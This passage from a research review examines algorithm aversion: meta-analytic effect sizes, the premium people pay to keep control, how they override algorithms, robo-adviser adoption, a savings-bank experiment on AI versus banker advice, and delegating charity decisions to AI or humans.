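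The effects also vary widely around the average. The team's posted results, *Descriptive Statistics*, give a 95% prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, the range in which the true effect in a new comparison is expected to fall. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about a third of comparisons would favour the AI. The table shows how the average changes with the type of study.

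| | Type of study | Average d | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's label | Robot | −0.83 | 13 |
| | Algorithm | −0.24 | 215 |
| | Assistant | −0.22 | 98 |
| | System | −0.17 | 102 |
| Domain | Transportation | −0.80 | 7 |
| | Legal and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| | Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| | Investing and finance | −0.26 | 60 |
| | Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| | Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | 81 |
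| | Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| Period | Before 2010 | −0.33 | 14 |
| | 2010–2014 | −0.47 | 29 |
| | 2015–2019 | −0.42 | 97 |
| | 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 300 |
| Human rival | Expert | −0.27 | 355 |
| | Non-expert | 0.01 | 83 |

The last comparison supports Hou and Jung's argument. People preferred human experts to AI but on average showed no preference between AI and human non-experts. The same results give less support to Castelo and colleagues' distinction between objective and subjective tasks, because the averages for the two (−0.19 and −0.26) were too close to tell apart.

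Aversion has also become much weaker since 2020. People may have grown used to AI, or the AI in the studies may have improved. But the averages for each period do not control for other differences between the studies, so part of the change could come from researchers studying different tasks or comparing algorithms with different kinds of people.

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but their evidence that payment reduces it is weak. Only 52 of the 440 effects came from studies with real incentives. Those averaged −0.16, compared with −0.22 for the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 21 effects from field settings averaged −0.25.

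### Capability and personalisation

In the other meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. They pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and the human otherwise (d = −0.50). By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a response to the AI would be more favourable than one to the human 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

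Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan, but diagnosing skin cancer does not meet both. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) explains that patients often prefer a human doctor even to a more accurate AI, because they feel medical decisions require an understanding of their circumstances.

The claim that people prefer AI where they think it is better is close to a truism. The claim about personalisation is more informative, because it implies that people will turn down an AI they consider more capable. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports averages of about −0.4 for tasks of this kind in several versions of the analysis, but these come from only 12 to 23 samples of participants, depending on the version.

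### Could coding and selection produce these results?

Participants in the original studies mostly did not say how capable they thought the AI was or whether they wanted a personalised decision, so Qin and colleagues had coders rate each decision context on both afterwards. The coders' views of what AI can do may have differed from those of participants in 2005, for example, and a coder who knows that people dislike AI doctors may be inclined to rate medicine as needing personalised decisions.

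Qin and colleagues tested how much such choices affected their results. People's preference for AI when it was seen as more capable and the task needed little personalisation held after the team moved the cut-offs between high and low ratings, removed eight outliers or dropped the lower-quality studies. It did not hold when the coders rated different features. The team first replaced capability with how analytical the task was. Analytical tasks with little need for personalisation should then have favoured AI most, but their average effect was −0.20. The team then kept capability and replaced personalisation with how emotional the task was. More capable AI averaged 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones, while less capable AI averaged about −0.5 for both. Perceived capability therefore seems to matter whether it is paired with personalisation or emotion, and how emotional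 a task is seems to matter much less than Castelo and colleagues' account would suggest.

The results also depend on which studies a meta-analysis includes. Qin and colleagues' list of articles, which ends in 2022, covers restaurant robots, computer-written news and automated job interviews as well as advice and forecasting. Many of these studies measure how people feel about being served or judged by a machine, which is different from letting one decide for them. The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was by far the strongest towards robots, while Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated AI more when it took the form of a physical robot. Zehnle and colleagues had only 13 effects for robots, so a few unusual studies could have produced their figure.

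Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.21 is small enough to be especially sensitive to the mix of studies. About four-fifths of their effects compare the AI with a human expert. If half had used non-experts and the average for each group stayed the same, the overall average would be about −0.13. If all had used non-experts, it would be roughly zero. No mix is the correct one, since in real life the alternative to an algorithm is sometimes a specialist and sometimes a friend.

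The average also doesn't measure algorithm aversion in the strict sense, which requires people to know that the algorithm does at least as well as a person. *Descriptive Statistics* codes the AI as performing at least as well as the human in only 137 of the 440 effects, and most of the others have no performance rating. Aversion still appeared where the AI and the human performed equally well, with an average of −0.23. Where the AI was superior, the average was −0.11, which is too close to zero to be sure of any aversion, but that group had only 35 effects.

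More recent work also suggests that the setting matters more than any general attitude to AI. Another meta-analysis, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that aversion weakens or even reverses in standardised hotels and in highly embarrassing situations, where guests may be glad to avoid a person's judgement.

### Doubt about ability or dislike of algorithms?

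Someone may choose a human because she thinks the human is better at the task, or because she dislikes relying on an algorithm however good it is. Better evidence about performance should change her mind only in the first case. Antoniou turned this idea into a model of a person who evaluates a piece of work after seeing some evidence of its quality:

aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

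Here w, the share of the judgement that rests on prior beliefs, is the precision of those beliefs divided by the combined precision of the beliefs and the evidence. Suppose someone believes that humans produce work 10 points better than algorithms, and also dislikes algorithms by the equivalent of 2 points. If her beliefs and the evidence are equally precise, w is 0.5 and her aversion is 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 points. If the evidence is nine times as precise as her beliefs, w is 0.1 and her aversion is 3 points. If the evidence is perfect, w is 0 and her aversion is 2 points.

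Antoniou tested the model in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK. Each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct, earning £1.50 plus 50 pence for every right judgement. Some participants read that economists had written the answers, others that AI chatbots had, and a control group read nothing about the source. The answers were the same regardless of the stated source. Half the participants got objective questions, with clear mathematical answers, and half got subjective ones about matters such as the effects of a rent freeze. If aversion came from doubts about ability, it should have been larger for the subjective questions, where the evidence was meant to be less precise.

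Participants showed no aversion to chatbots on either kind of question. Their scores were the number of answers they accepted minus the number they rejected, from −5 to 5. Answers attributed to economists scored 0.26 higher than those attributed to chatbots on the subjective questions and 0.12 lower on the objective ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. On the objective questions, participants told that economists or chatbots had written the answers scored them about one point higher than the control group did. Participants who reported more trust in algorithms gave the chatbots' answers higher scores, but a second measure of trust, averaged over six specific tasks, did not predict their judgements.

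The experiment cannot rule out a modest aversion. Antoniou calculated that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect, and treated any difference below 1.5 points as negligible, a wide margin on this scale. The two sets of questions may also not have varied the evidence as intended. Participants judged 1.18 more answers correctly in the subjective set than in the objective one, which suggests that the objective questions were harder to judge, although they were meant to be clearer. Comparing the two sets therefore might not have revealed the source of an aversion even if one had appeared.

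Other evidence suggests that beliefs about ability explain only part of the preference for humans. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. Those who did not shift may dislike algorithms, or they may have found the information unconvincing. They may also have cared about who made the decision. Antoniou's experiment could not detect this because its participants judged finished answers and did not have to hand over a decision.

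## Do people resist algorithms, or giving up control?

Someone who won't let a program invest her savings may refuse a human fund manager just as firmly. To separate the two motives, experiments need to include a human delegate with the same track record as the algorithm. People who want to decide for themselves will refuse both, while people who dislike only algorithms will accept the human.

An invented example shows how to put a price on control. A woman earns $10 for each correct answer, whether she or a delegate gives it. She is right 65% of the time but refuses to hand over to the delegate until it is right 80% of the time. She is therefore willing to give up as much as 15 percentage points of accuracy, or $1.50 per question, to answer for herself. If she knows how accurate she is, this is her control premium. If she thinks she is right 72% of the time, 7 of the 15 points come from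 overconfidence, and she is knowingly giving up only the other 8 points, or 80 cents per question.

Even those 8 points may include a dislike of the delegate:

extra accuracy demanded = value of deciding + dislike of that kind of delegate

Suppose someone would hand a decision to an algorithm only if it were right at least 80% of the time, but would accept a person who is right 75% of the time. She gives up the same decision either way, so the 5-point difference must come from a greater dislike of algorithms. If she demanded 80% from the person too, she would have no special objection to algorithms. But the difference doesn't show how much she values making the decision herself, because that value raises both thresholds equally. Someone who loves making decisions and someone who distrusts every delegate equally could give the same answers.

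### What people pay to decide for themselves

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured the premium with human partners rather than an algorithm. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, previewed logic questions from their own quiz and a partner's, and estimated the chance that they or the partner would get each one right. They then chose repeatedly between betting on one of their own answers and betting on one of the partner's, with a correct answer paying $20 in either case. By their own estimates, betting on themselves offered the higher expected earnings in 56.4% of these choices, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8–15% of the expected earnings from the bets.

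The gap may be smaller when the cost is easier to see. An earlier draft, *The Control Premium* (2012), reports that 86 participants made their choices with their own estimates on the screen. They backed themselves 59.9% of the time, when their estimates implied about 56%. Another 22, who saw the questions but never gave estimates, backed themselves 64.9% of the time. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

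Most participants paid nothing measurable for control. Of the 69 whose choices followed a consistent rule, 45 always bet in line with their own estimates. Another 18 gave up expected winnings, about $3 a bet on average, to bet on themselves, and six did so to bet on their partner. Some participants learned their partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many past participants had answered the question correctly. This information did not lower the average participant's premium for control, so uncertainty about the partner is probably not the main reason people pay it.

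In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) used computer algorithms as the delegates and told participants so. They analysed the choices of 50 people recruited through University College London, who had to pick the better of two shapes. In one block of trials the better shape won £10, and in another it avoided a £10 loss. The better shape was random, so participants were right half the time whatever they did. After practising, they could hand each new choice to a different algorithm, whose success rate and fee they could see. Participants received the average result of ten randomly drawn trials on top of a fixed £7.

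Half of the algorithms were worth using, but participants delegated in only 29% of trials. They turned down nearly half of the good offers and accepted about 5% of the bad ones, which cost them an average of about 70 pence a trial. The average participant was equally likely to delegate or decide alone when an offer was worth £8.15, the value of a free algorithm that is right 81.5% of the time. Deciding alone was worth £5, so the control premium was £3.15. Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, and correcting for this lowers the premium to £2.50.

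For losses, the corrected premium was £3.53, but this figure is not very reliable. The estimated thresholds behind it vary too much to all lie between −£10 and £0, so some people's thresholds in the statistical model must fall outside the range of possible offers. Delegation rates are more reliable, and they were almost identical for gains and losses.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knowingly pay for the intrinsic value of choosing. Their evidence is that participants could estimate fairly accurately how often their delegation decisions were right. But someone can know how many mistakes she makes without realising that nearly all of them are refusals to delegate. The experiment also had no human delegate, so the premium may include some dislike of algorithms. The premium was 25% of the prize, compared with 3–6% in the quiz experiment, but the tasks and methods differ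 too much to attribute the difference to the algorithm.

### An AI and a human, offered to the same people

In two paid laboratory experiments reported in December 2025, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf offered each participant an AI agent and, separately, a human agent. One experiment involved hiring, which the researchers class as social decision-making, and the other involved forecasting, an analytical task. The experiments also differed in the kind and number of decisions.

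Participants delegated too little to both the human and the AI agent, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did. They under-delegated more to the human than to the AI, so a special dislike of algorithms can't explain their reluctance on average.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that the reluctance comes more from a general preference for autonomy than from distrust of AI. That is the most natural reading, but participants would have behaved the same way if they doubted what they were told about both agents' performance. Asking the same people about both agents may also have encouraged them to compare the two, whereas someone deciding whether to use a real system often has no human delegate in mind.

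In experiments with other designs, people also choose an algorithm more often than an ordinary person of equal accuracy. In a supplementary study for their 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues had 2,014 people choose between their own forecasts and those of either a statistical model or a past participant. They told everyone that the alternative forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not change the forecasts, 46% chose the model and 21% chose the person.

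For *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American students had ranked on a maths test, with up to 15 Swiss francs at stake. In one condition of the experiment, run in autumn 2021, participants had to hand the prediction to either a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time. Since they gave up control either way, this preference reflects only what they thought of the model and the other person.

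In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025), 841 participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that left them different amounts of control and offered different benefits, in financial and romantic settings. The team found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Both control and benefits affected people's choices, and their relative importance depended on the setting.

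Control can also be unwelcome. In the charity experiment of Hüholt and Szech, some people may have delegated to escape responsibility for the decision.

### How much control do people want to keep?

If people value control, they should be more willing to use an algorithm whose decisions they can change. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in 2016 with the maths-test task that Sele and Chugunova later borrowed. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, again knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

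In Study 1, 288 people in a laboratory could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Some had to either accept the model's 20 forecasts unchanged or reject them. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the forecasts. In Study 2, 816 online workers could earn up to 50 cents, and those allowed to adjust the forecasts could move each one by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The table shows how often people in these and other experiments chose the option named in the second column, when they could change the result and when they could not.

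| Experiment | Option chosen | No right to change it | Right to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | Model over own forecasts | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | Model over own forecasts | 47% | 68–71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, supplementary study | Model over own forecasts | 46% | 69% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, supplementary study | Past participant over own forecasts | 21% | 41% |
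| Normann and colleagues | Pricing algorithm over own prices | 53% | 82% |
| Sele and Chugunova | Model over another person | 66% | 73% |

In Study 2, how much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. Of those who could move the forecasts by 10 percentiles, 71% chose the model, compared with 68% of those who could move them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles could change the bonus by 10 cents at most, and usually not at all, so participants can't have wanted the right to adjust mainly for the money. The experiment's design may account for part of that right's appeal. People who accepted the model's unchangeable forecasts still had to make 20 of their own, which counted for nothing, whereas the right to adjust gave that work a purpose.

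The supplementary study also shows that people want this control over human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. Being allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model by 23 percentage points and use of the past participant by 20, a difference small enough to be chance. Sele and Chugunova did find that being allowed to adjust forecasts shifted people from the human to the model, but only by 7 points.

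Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025), in *Delegating decisions to a lottery can reduce preference for control*, found that partial control was also enough when no algorithm was involved. Their laboratory participants solved tasks and could have their pay depend on their own answer, a partner's, or a random draw between the two. People preferred their own answer to the partner's, but not to the draw. If full control were worth 8 percentage points to someone and a 50% chance of control were worth half that, she should still prefer her own answer to the draw by 4 points. The results suggest that some control satisfies people almost as well as full control, although a smaller preference would also be harder to detect.

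Normann and colleagues' pricing experiment is harder to interpret, because firms had a strategic reason not to commit to an algorithm. When only one of two firms outsourced its pricing, it earned an average of 57 points a round and its rival earned 95. Many rivals checked whether they were facing the algorithm and then repeatedly undercut it, which left the outsourcing firm with only 21 points a round. Outsourcing still earned more on average whatever the rival did, since two firms that both set their own prices earned only 50 points each. But participants who had been badly undercut had a reason to stop delegating, and adoption under Outsourcing fell over the five games.

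People also say they want to keep some control over current AI agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people were often happy for an agent to do much of a task if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Their willingness to delegate varied greatly between tasks, and those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. These are stated preferences, and none of the experiments above had people supervise an agent that acts across many tasks.

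### Do people use the right to override well?

People who can adjust an algorithm's output often make it worse. In Study 3 of their 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 online workers to use a model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or to change them freely. Over the first ten forecasts, workers who could change the forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to use them unchanged. The larger errors lowered the average bonus only slightly, from 19 cents to 18.

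Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. The average errors were:

- own forecasts only: 24.5 percentiles
- model's forecasts with unlimited changes: 20.3
- model's forecasts unchanged: 18.2
- model's forecasts with changes of up to 10 percentiles: 17.9

Because people picked their own method, these differences may partly reflect who chose which one. Still, they show how letting people make adjustments can help overall even when the adjustments themselves add nothing. In Study 2, 47% of people used the model when they couldn't change it. With the errors above, the average error for the whole group would be 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5 percentiles. If 71% used the model with changes of up to 10 percentiles, the average would fall to about 19.8. Nearly all of the gain comes from people who would otherwise have ignored the model.

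Some people may also become more willing to delegate fully after they have had the chance to intervene. In Study 3, 30% of participants who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round chose to use the model unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. But the participants who could not adjust the forecasts had made none of their own, so they had not yet learned how inaccurate they were at forecasting.

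Sele and Chugunova let participants adjust predictions by any amount, and their participants also made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change a recommendation when its error was large, and when they did, they tended to change it by less. This is a serious weakness if human adjustment is meant to prevent bad decisions. It is not surprising in this task, though, because the model probably errs most on students whose profiles are misleading, and people who see the same profiles are likely to be misled too.

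In the pricing experiment, overrides eliminated the benefit of higher adoption. When both firms outsourced, each earned 120 points a round. When both adopted the algorithm but could override it, each earned 69. One common mistake was undercutting a rival when the algorithm recommended the high price of 4. Undercutting by one earned 180 points in that round but 30 in the next, when both firms charged the punishment price of 1, for a total of 210. Charging 4 in both rounds would have earned 240.

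Participants also overrode the algorithm during the punishment, when they should have followed it. It would recommend returning to a price of 4 only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. In each game, participants charged more than 1 in 32–43% of the rounds in which it recommended 1, which prolonged the price war they were presumably trying to end. By the last game, the average market price was 2.2 with recommendations, 2.7 with outsourcing and 3.1 in markets where no algorithm was available. The lower prices helped customers but hurt the firms, and participants had adopted the algorithm to earn more.

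None of these experiments gave people much chance to improve on the algorithm by overriding it. The forecasters saw only the information the model had already used, and the sellers faced an algorithm designed for exactly the market they were in. Dietvorst and colleagues cite evidence that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information the algorithm lacks.

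## Do people let algorithms invest their money?

Many people already let software manage some of their savings. A robo-adviser is an online service that recommends or runs a portfolio, usually of low-cost index funds, based on a customer's answers about her goals and tolerance for risk. Customers could instead use a human fund manager, invest on their own judgement, or leave the money in the bank. Several experiments recreate parts of this choice with real payments.

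### Algorithm, fund manager or oneself

In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2020), Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues studied 550 working adults in Sweden in January and February 2019. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to split 100 kronor (about $11) between two or five assets, whose returns depended on a coin toss. One decision, drawn at random, would determine the participant's pay. Participants could then replace their own decisions with those of a delegate. Some could delegate to an investment algorithm, some to a finance professional who would earn exactly what the participant earned, and some to a finance professional paid a flat fee of 200 kronor.

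Of the clients offered the algorithm, 37.9% let it invest their money, compared with 25.9% of those offered a professional who shared the client's result and 16.9% of those offered a professional on a flat fee. Clients saw no past returns. They picked a risk level from 1 to 4, and the researchers told them that the algorithm would maximise their expected profit at that level. For example, asset A might pay 2.40 kronor per krona if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while asset B pays nothing on heads and 0.80 on tails. With 100 kronor at level 1, the algorithm would put 25 in A and 75 in B, which guarantees 60 kronor. At level 4, it would put all 100 in A, for an even chance of 240 kronor or nothing.

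Clients who wanted to delegate also had to bid for it, offering up to 50 kronor against a randomly drawn price. The bids averaged 31 to 35 kronor, with no significant difference between the three kinds of delegate. Participants earned an average of 239 kronor, a little under $30. Investment returns were added to a guaranteed 100 kronor, which a bad investment could not reduce.

The algorithm's 12-point lead over professionals who shared the client's result could have explanations other than a liking for machines. The algorithm followed a fixed rule for each risk level, whereas a professional had to interpret what the client wanted. Professionals' interpretations varied so much that a quarter of the portfolios they built for level 2 were riskier than half of those they built for level 3. Clients also seem to have cared about motives, because professionals on a flat fee attracted 9 points fewer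 clients than those who shared the result. The algorithm in the experiment earned no pay, but a real robo-adviser belongs to a company that profits from its customers.

Even so, 62% of the clients offered the algorithm kept their own portfolios. They had already made all 25 decisions, so delegating saved them no work. Clients who had made better investment decisions were less likely to choose the algorithm, by about 8 percentage points for each standard deviation of decision quality. This is consistent with people delegating partly because they need the help.

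In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) had young adults choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm, with no option to invest for themselves. Their pay depended on the one they picked. Participants cared about returns but had no strong preference about whether the human or the algorithm earned them. After seeing a mistake, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the human, which counts against the explanation that Dietvorst and colleagues gave for their forecasting results. In *Robo-advice and the future of delegated investment*, Merkle (2020) adds that participants favoured the algorithm at first and in the long run, though fewer followed it just after it made investment mistakes.

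People sound much more hostile about algorithms when they only have to give an opinion. *Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports three online studies in which 2,380 people rated how acceptable it was for a fund manager or a computer algorithm to choose which companies a fund should hold. The algorithm scored lower in all three, by 0.3 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

This hostility disappeared when money was at stake. In the fourth study, 705 people saw a year of price history for several stocks and chose either a neural network or a group of people with investment knowledge to manage their investments. Their pay for taking part doubled if their choice predicted the prices more accurately. Of the participants, 52% chose the algorithm, which is not significantly different from half. The share was 47.8% for stocks in morally controversial industries and 56.5% for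 other stocks.

In the fifth study, 743 people made a similar choice after learning that the humans and the algorithm had performed about equally well overall. Of these, 57.3% chose the humans, and the type of stock made no difference. Niszczota and Kaszás suggest that people in the fourth study had expected the algorithm to do better, which offset their dislike of it. But the fifth study also removed the bonus for choosing the better forecaster, which could explain the change just as well. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, where participants earned money for accuracy, most chose a model over an equally accurate person.

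### Why investment losses are weak evidence of aversion

Forecasts of a student's rank or a state's airline traffic can be checked against a correct answer, so participants could see exactly how far off each forecaster was. Investment results depend on luck as well as judgement, so a good algorithm will often do worse than a less skilled human.

Suppose an algorithm earns an average of 1 percentage point a year more than a fund manager, and the yearly difference between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ignoring compounding,

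chance that the algorithm is ahead after n years = Φ(√n × 1/10)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The algorithm would be ahead 54% of the time after one year, 62% after ten and 74% after forty. An investor would have to wait about 270 years for the figure to reach 95%.

The share-price task of Filiz and colleagues was much more informative. If a student guessed and the errors were independent, the same kind of calculation shows that the 70%-accurate algorithm would be ahead 82% of the time after ten rounds and 97% after forty. Unlike most investors, the students could therefore discover from experience that the algorithm was better.

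Someone who leaves an algorithm after a bad year may dislike algorithms, or she may be moving her money to whoever did best recently. Germann and Merkle found that participants moved to the algorithm more slowly because they couldn't separate skill from luck. Someone who makes this mistake will stay with a lucky fund manager even if she has nothing against algorithms. As with forecasting errors, only a comparison with a human who made the same loss can distinguish the two motives.

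Noise may also make people more forgiving, because investors know that losses are inevitable and may not necessarily take one loss as a sign that an algorithm is broken. Merkle also suggests that people see finance as a natural place for algorithms because it involves so many numbers. The lack of aversion among investors is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a clear error in a task with a correct answer.

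Investors' willingness to use algorithms complicates Dietvorst and Bharti's finding that people avoid algorithms when outcomes are very uncertain, since share prices are very uncertain. But their participants were hoping to make a near-perfect forecast themselves, which an investor choosing between two managers is not trying to do.

### What a banker adds to an algorithm's advice

The most realistic experiment took place in autumn 2021 at two branches of one of Germany's largest savings banks. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from an AI with advice from a banker who had used the AI. Customers always made the final decision themselves, so the experiment measured how much they followed advice rather than whether they would delegate.

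The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. It predicted whether a borrower would default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, and was right about 73% of loans it had not seen before. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, looked at the AI's risk ratings and gave their final recommendations. Two recommendations were drawn at random, and bankers earned €10 for each correct one. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. They were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

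Next, research assistants approached customers in the branches. The analysis covers 130 of them. Each received €10 for taking part and considered ten loans, with €100 to invest or keep each time. The customers decided once without advice and again with it. The researchers paid 20 of them the result of one randomly drawn decision, about €108 on average.

One group received the AI's advice. A second group received a banker's advice and was told that the banker had worked with the AI and had the final say. A third group received the same banker's advice but was not told about the AI.

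For four of the ten loans, the AI and the banker gave the same recommendation and risk rating. Customers' final decisions on those loans matched the advice 68.3% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2% when a banker was involved. After adjusting for differences between customers and other factors, Yang and colleagues estimated that involving a banker raised this rate by 15.5 percentage points. Customers followed the banker about as often when they did not know about the AI, so the combination of human and machine does not seem to explain the effect.

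The bankers added almost nothing to the accuracy of the advice. For each loan, customers saw the recommendation that bankers had made most often, which differed from the AI's for only two loans. The bankers rejected one that the borrower later repaid, and approved a good one that the AI had rejected. Both sets of recommendations were right about seven loans out of ten.

Greater acceptance helps customers only if the advice is good. If a recommendation is right with probability q, a customer who follows it makes a good decision with probability q, and one who does the opposite makes a good decision with probability 1 − q. If customers are as likely to follow bad advice as good advice, then

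change in good decisions = change in share who follow the advice × (2q − 1)

An 11-point rise in acceptance produces 4.4 points more good decisions when q is 0.7, but 2.2 points fewer when q is 0.4. So a banker who makes advice more persuasive without improving it makes bad advice more harmful.

Yang and colleagues report that customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved. That is probably far more than a bank could expect in general. Their statistical model includes a separate control for every combination of loan and advice, so it can estimate the banker's effect only from the four loans with identical advice. The advice on those four loans was always right, so following it was unusually profitable.

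The model also uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss. Suppose everyone has €100, and 20% of people in one group and 10% in another lose all of it, while the rest keep theirs. The average payoff is €80 in the first group and €90 in the second, which is 12.5% higher, but the model's estimate of the increase would be about 59%.

The banker raised acceptance by 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, but only the effect for riskier loans was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues interpret this to mean that people need more human reassurance under uncertainty. But of the four loans on which the AI and the banker gave identical advice, the two riskier ones were the two they advised against. Customers may simply take a warning more seriously when it comes from a banker.

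The descriptions of the advisers differed too. Customers who received a banker's advice read that the banker's commission gave the banker no reason to mislead them, while those who received only the AI's advice got no such assurance. This could matter a good deal, because the Swedish clients responded strongly to the professionals' pay.

Yang and colleagues addressed this in an online experiment in the summer of 2024. They gave 87 German speakers the same advice about all ten loans, described the advisers similarly, and stated an accuracy of 70% for both. A banker's involvement still raised acceptance, by about 7 points after adjustment. This is less than half the estimate from the branches, though the difference could be due to chance.

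Before learning who their adviser was, the online participants guessed on average that an AI would be right about 70% of the time and that a banker working alone would be right less often, so expecting better advice does not explain why they followed the banker. Those who felt more emotional trust in their adviser were more likely to follow the advice, but they reported that trust after deciding, so the decision may have caused the trust.

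### From experiments to real savings

In late 2019, Merkle surveyed 2,061 German adults and found that only 2% had ever invested with a robo-adviser. Among those with investment experience, 5% had. Earlier that year, 38% of the Swedish participants had chosen an algorithm when offered one in the experiment. Only 29% of the Germans had some idea of what an investment algorithm was, and most people never face a direct choice between an algorithm and a human manager, so much of the gap probably isn't due to aversion.

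According to Merkle, a 2015 projection put robo-advisers' assets at $8 trillion by 2020, but the total in 2019 was closer to $1 trillion. Adoption has since increased, at least among people who pay for advice. Yang and colleagues cite a survey by the investment company Vanguard suggesting that AI-based advice made up 23% of the market in 2022.

The economics of robo-advice may have held it back as much as customers' attitudes did. In Germany, a robo-adviser typically charged about 0.5% a year on a portfolio of around €20,000, or €100. Attracting each new customer cost between €500 and €1,000, which took five to ten years of fees to recover. Many people are also unwilling to pay for financial advice from anyone. In a 2010 British survey that Merkle cites, two-thirds said they would pay nothing for it.

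Price and awareness don't fully explain the reluctance. *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors* (Filiz) describes a paid experiment in which participants had to spread money across investments. Many split it equally, which lowered their earnings. They tried harder and did better when investing for someone else, but even then they consulted a robo-adviser in only about 40% of cases.

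The experiments may also understate people's caution, because nobody in them risked their own savings. The bank's customers invested money from the researchers, and the Swedish participants could not lose their initial 100 kronor. *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (Bizer and Filiz, 2024) reports that people are less willing to use a superior algorithm when they could make a loss.

Robo-advisers also struggle to attract people who don't yet invest, although these people may have the most to gain from cheap, diversified portfolios. In the fifth study by Niszczota and Kaszás, the preference for human advisers was clear among people who held no stocks or mutual funds but not among those who did. Merkle argues that inexperienced investors want someone to encourage them to take risks and to calm them when markets fall.

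The savings-bank experiment suggests that involving a person could win over some reluctant investors, and companies have tried it. Betterment, one of the first robo-advisers, has added human advisers. Early reports suggested that customers of such services seldom consult the advisers, but most of those customers had signed up when the service was fully automated, so they were probably the people least interested in talking to an adviser.

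## Do people delegate to algorithms to avoid blame?

An investor who delegates usually hopes to earn more, but a manager who has to dismiss someone may care less about choosing well than about not being the one who chose. If she delegates and the result is bad, other people may punish her less, and she may feel less guilty. Either could give her a reason to use an algorithm even if she doubted it would choose well.

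### Judging machines and using them

As observers, people generally object to machines making moral decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies based on imagined cases in driving, criminal justice, medicine and war. In the first, 242 online workers earned a flat 20 cents for reading about a new car model in which either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program.

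In later studies, people still objected even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute the objection partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. People objected less when the machine only gave advice, or when the description made its superior expertise very obvious.

None of these participants were making the decision themselves, but people who are can also be reluctant to use a machine. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) gave laboratory participants a task that affected a third person's earnings, and found them reluctant to delegate it to a machine. Observers also rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. The task was mathematical and had correct answers, so anyone who delegated it could turn out to have chosen a worse performer. People may be more willing to delegate the many moral dilemmas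 that have no correct answer.

### Two experiments with a real moral decision

Hüholt and Szech used a dilemma of this kind in two charity experiments, and their analysis covers 5,639 people. The first experiment involved 800 people, mostly students at a technical university in Karlsruhe. By default, the donation went towards a mosquito net for one child, and participants had 20 seconds to switch it to vitamin A for seven children. The set-up borrows from the trolley problem, in which a bystander must decide whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several.

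Participants knew nothing about how well the AI or the human delegate would choose, and if they delegated, they would never learn which charity received the money. Of those offered the AI, 17% delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second experiment, which used broader samples of Germans and Americans, 27.8% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 18.3% of those offered a person. The gap between the AI and the person did not differ significantly by country, age, gender or ethnicity.

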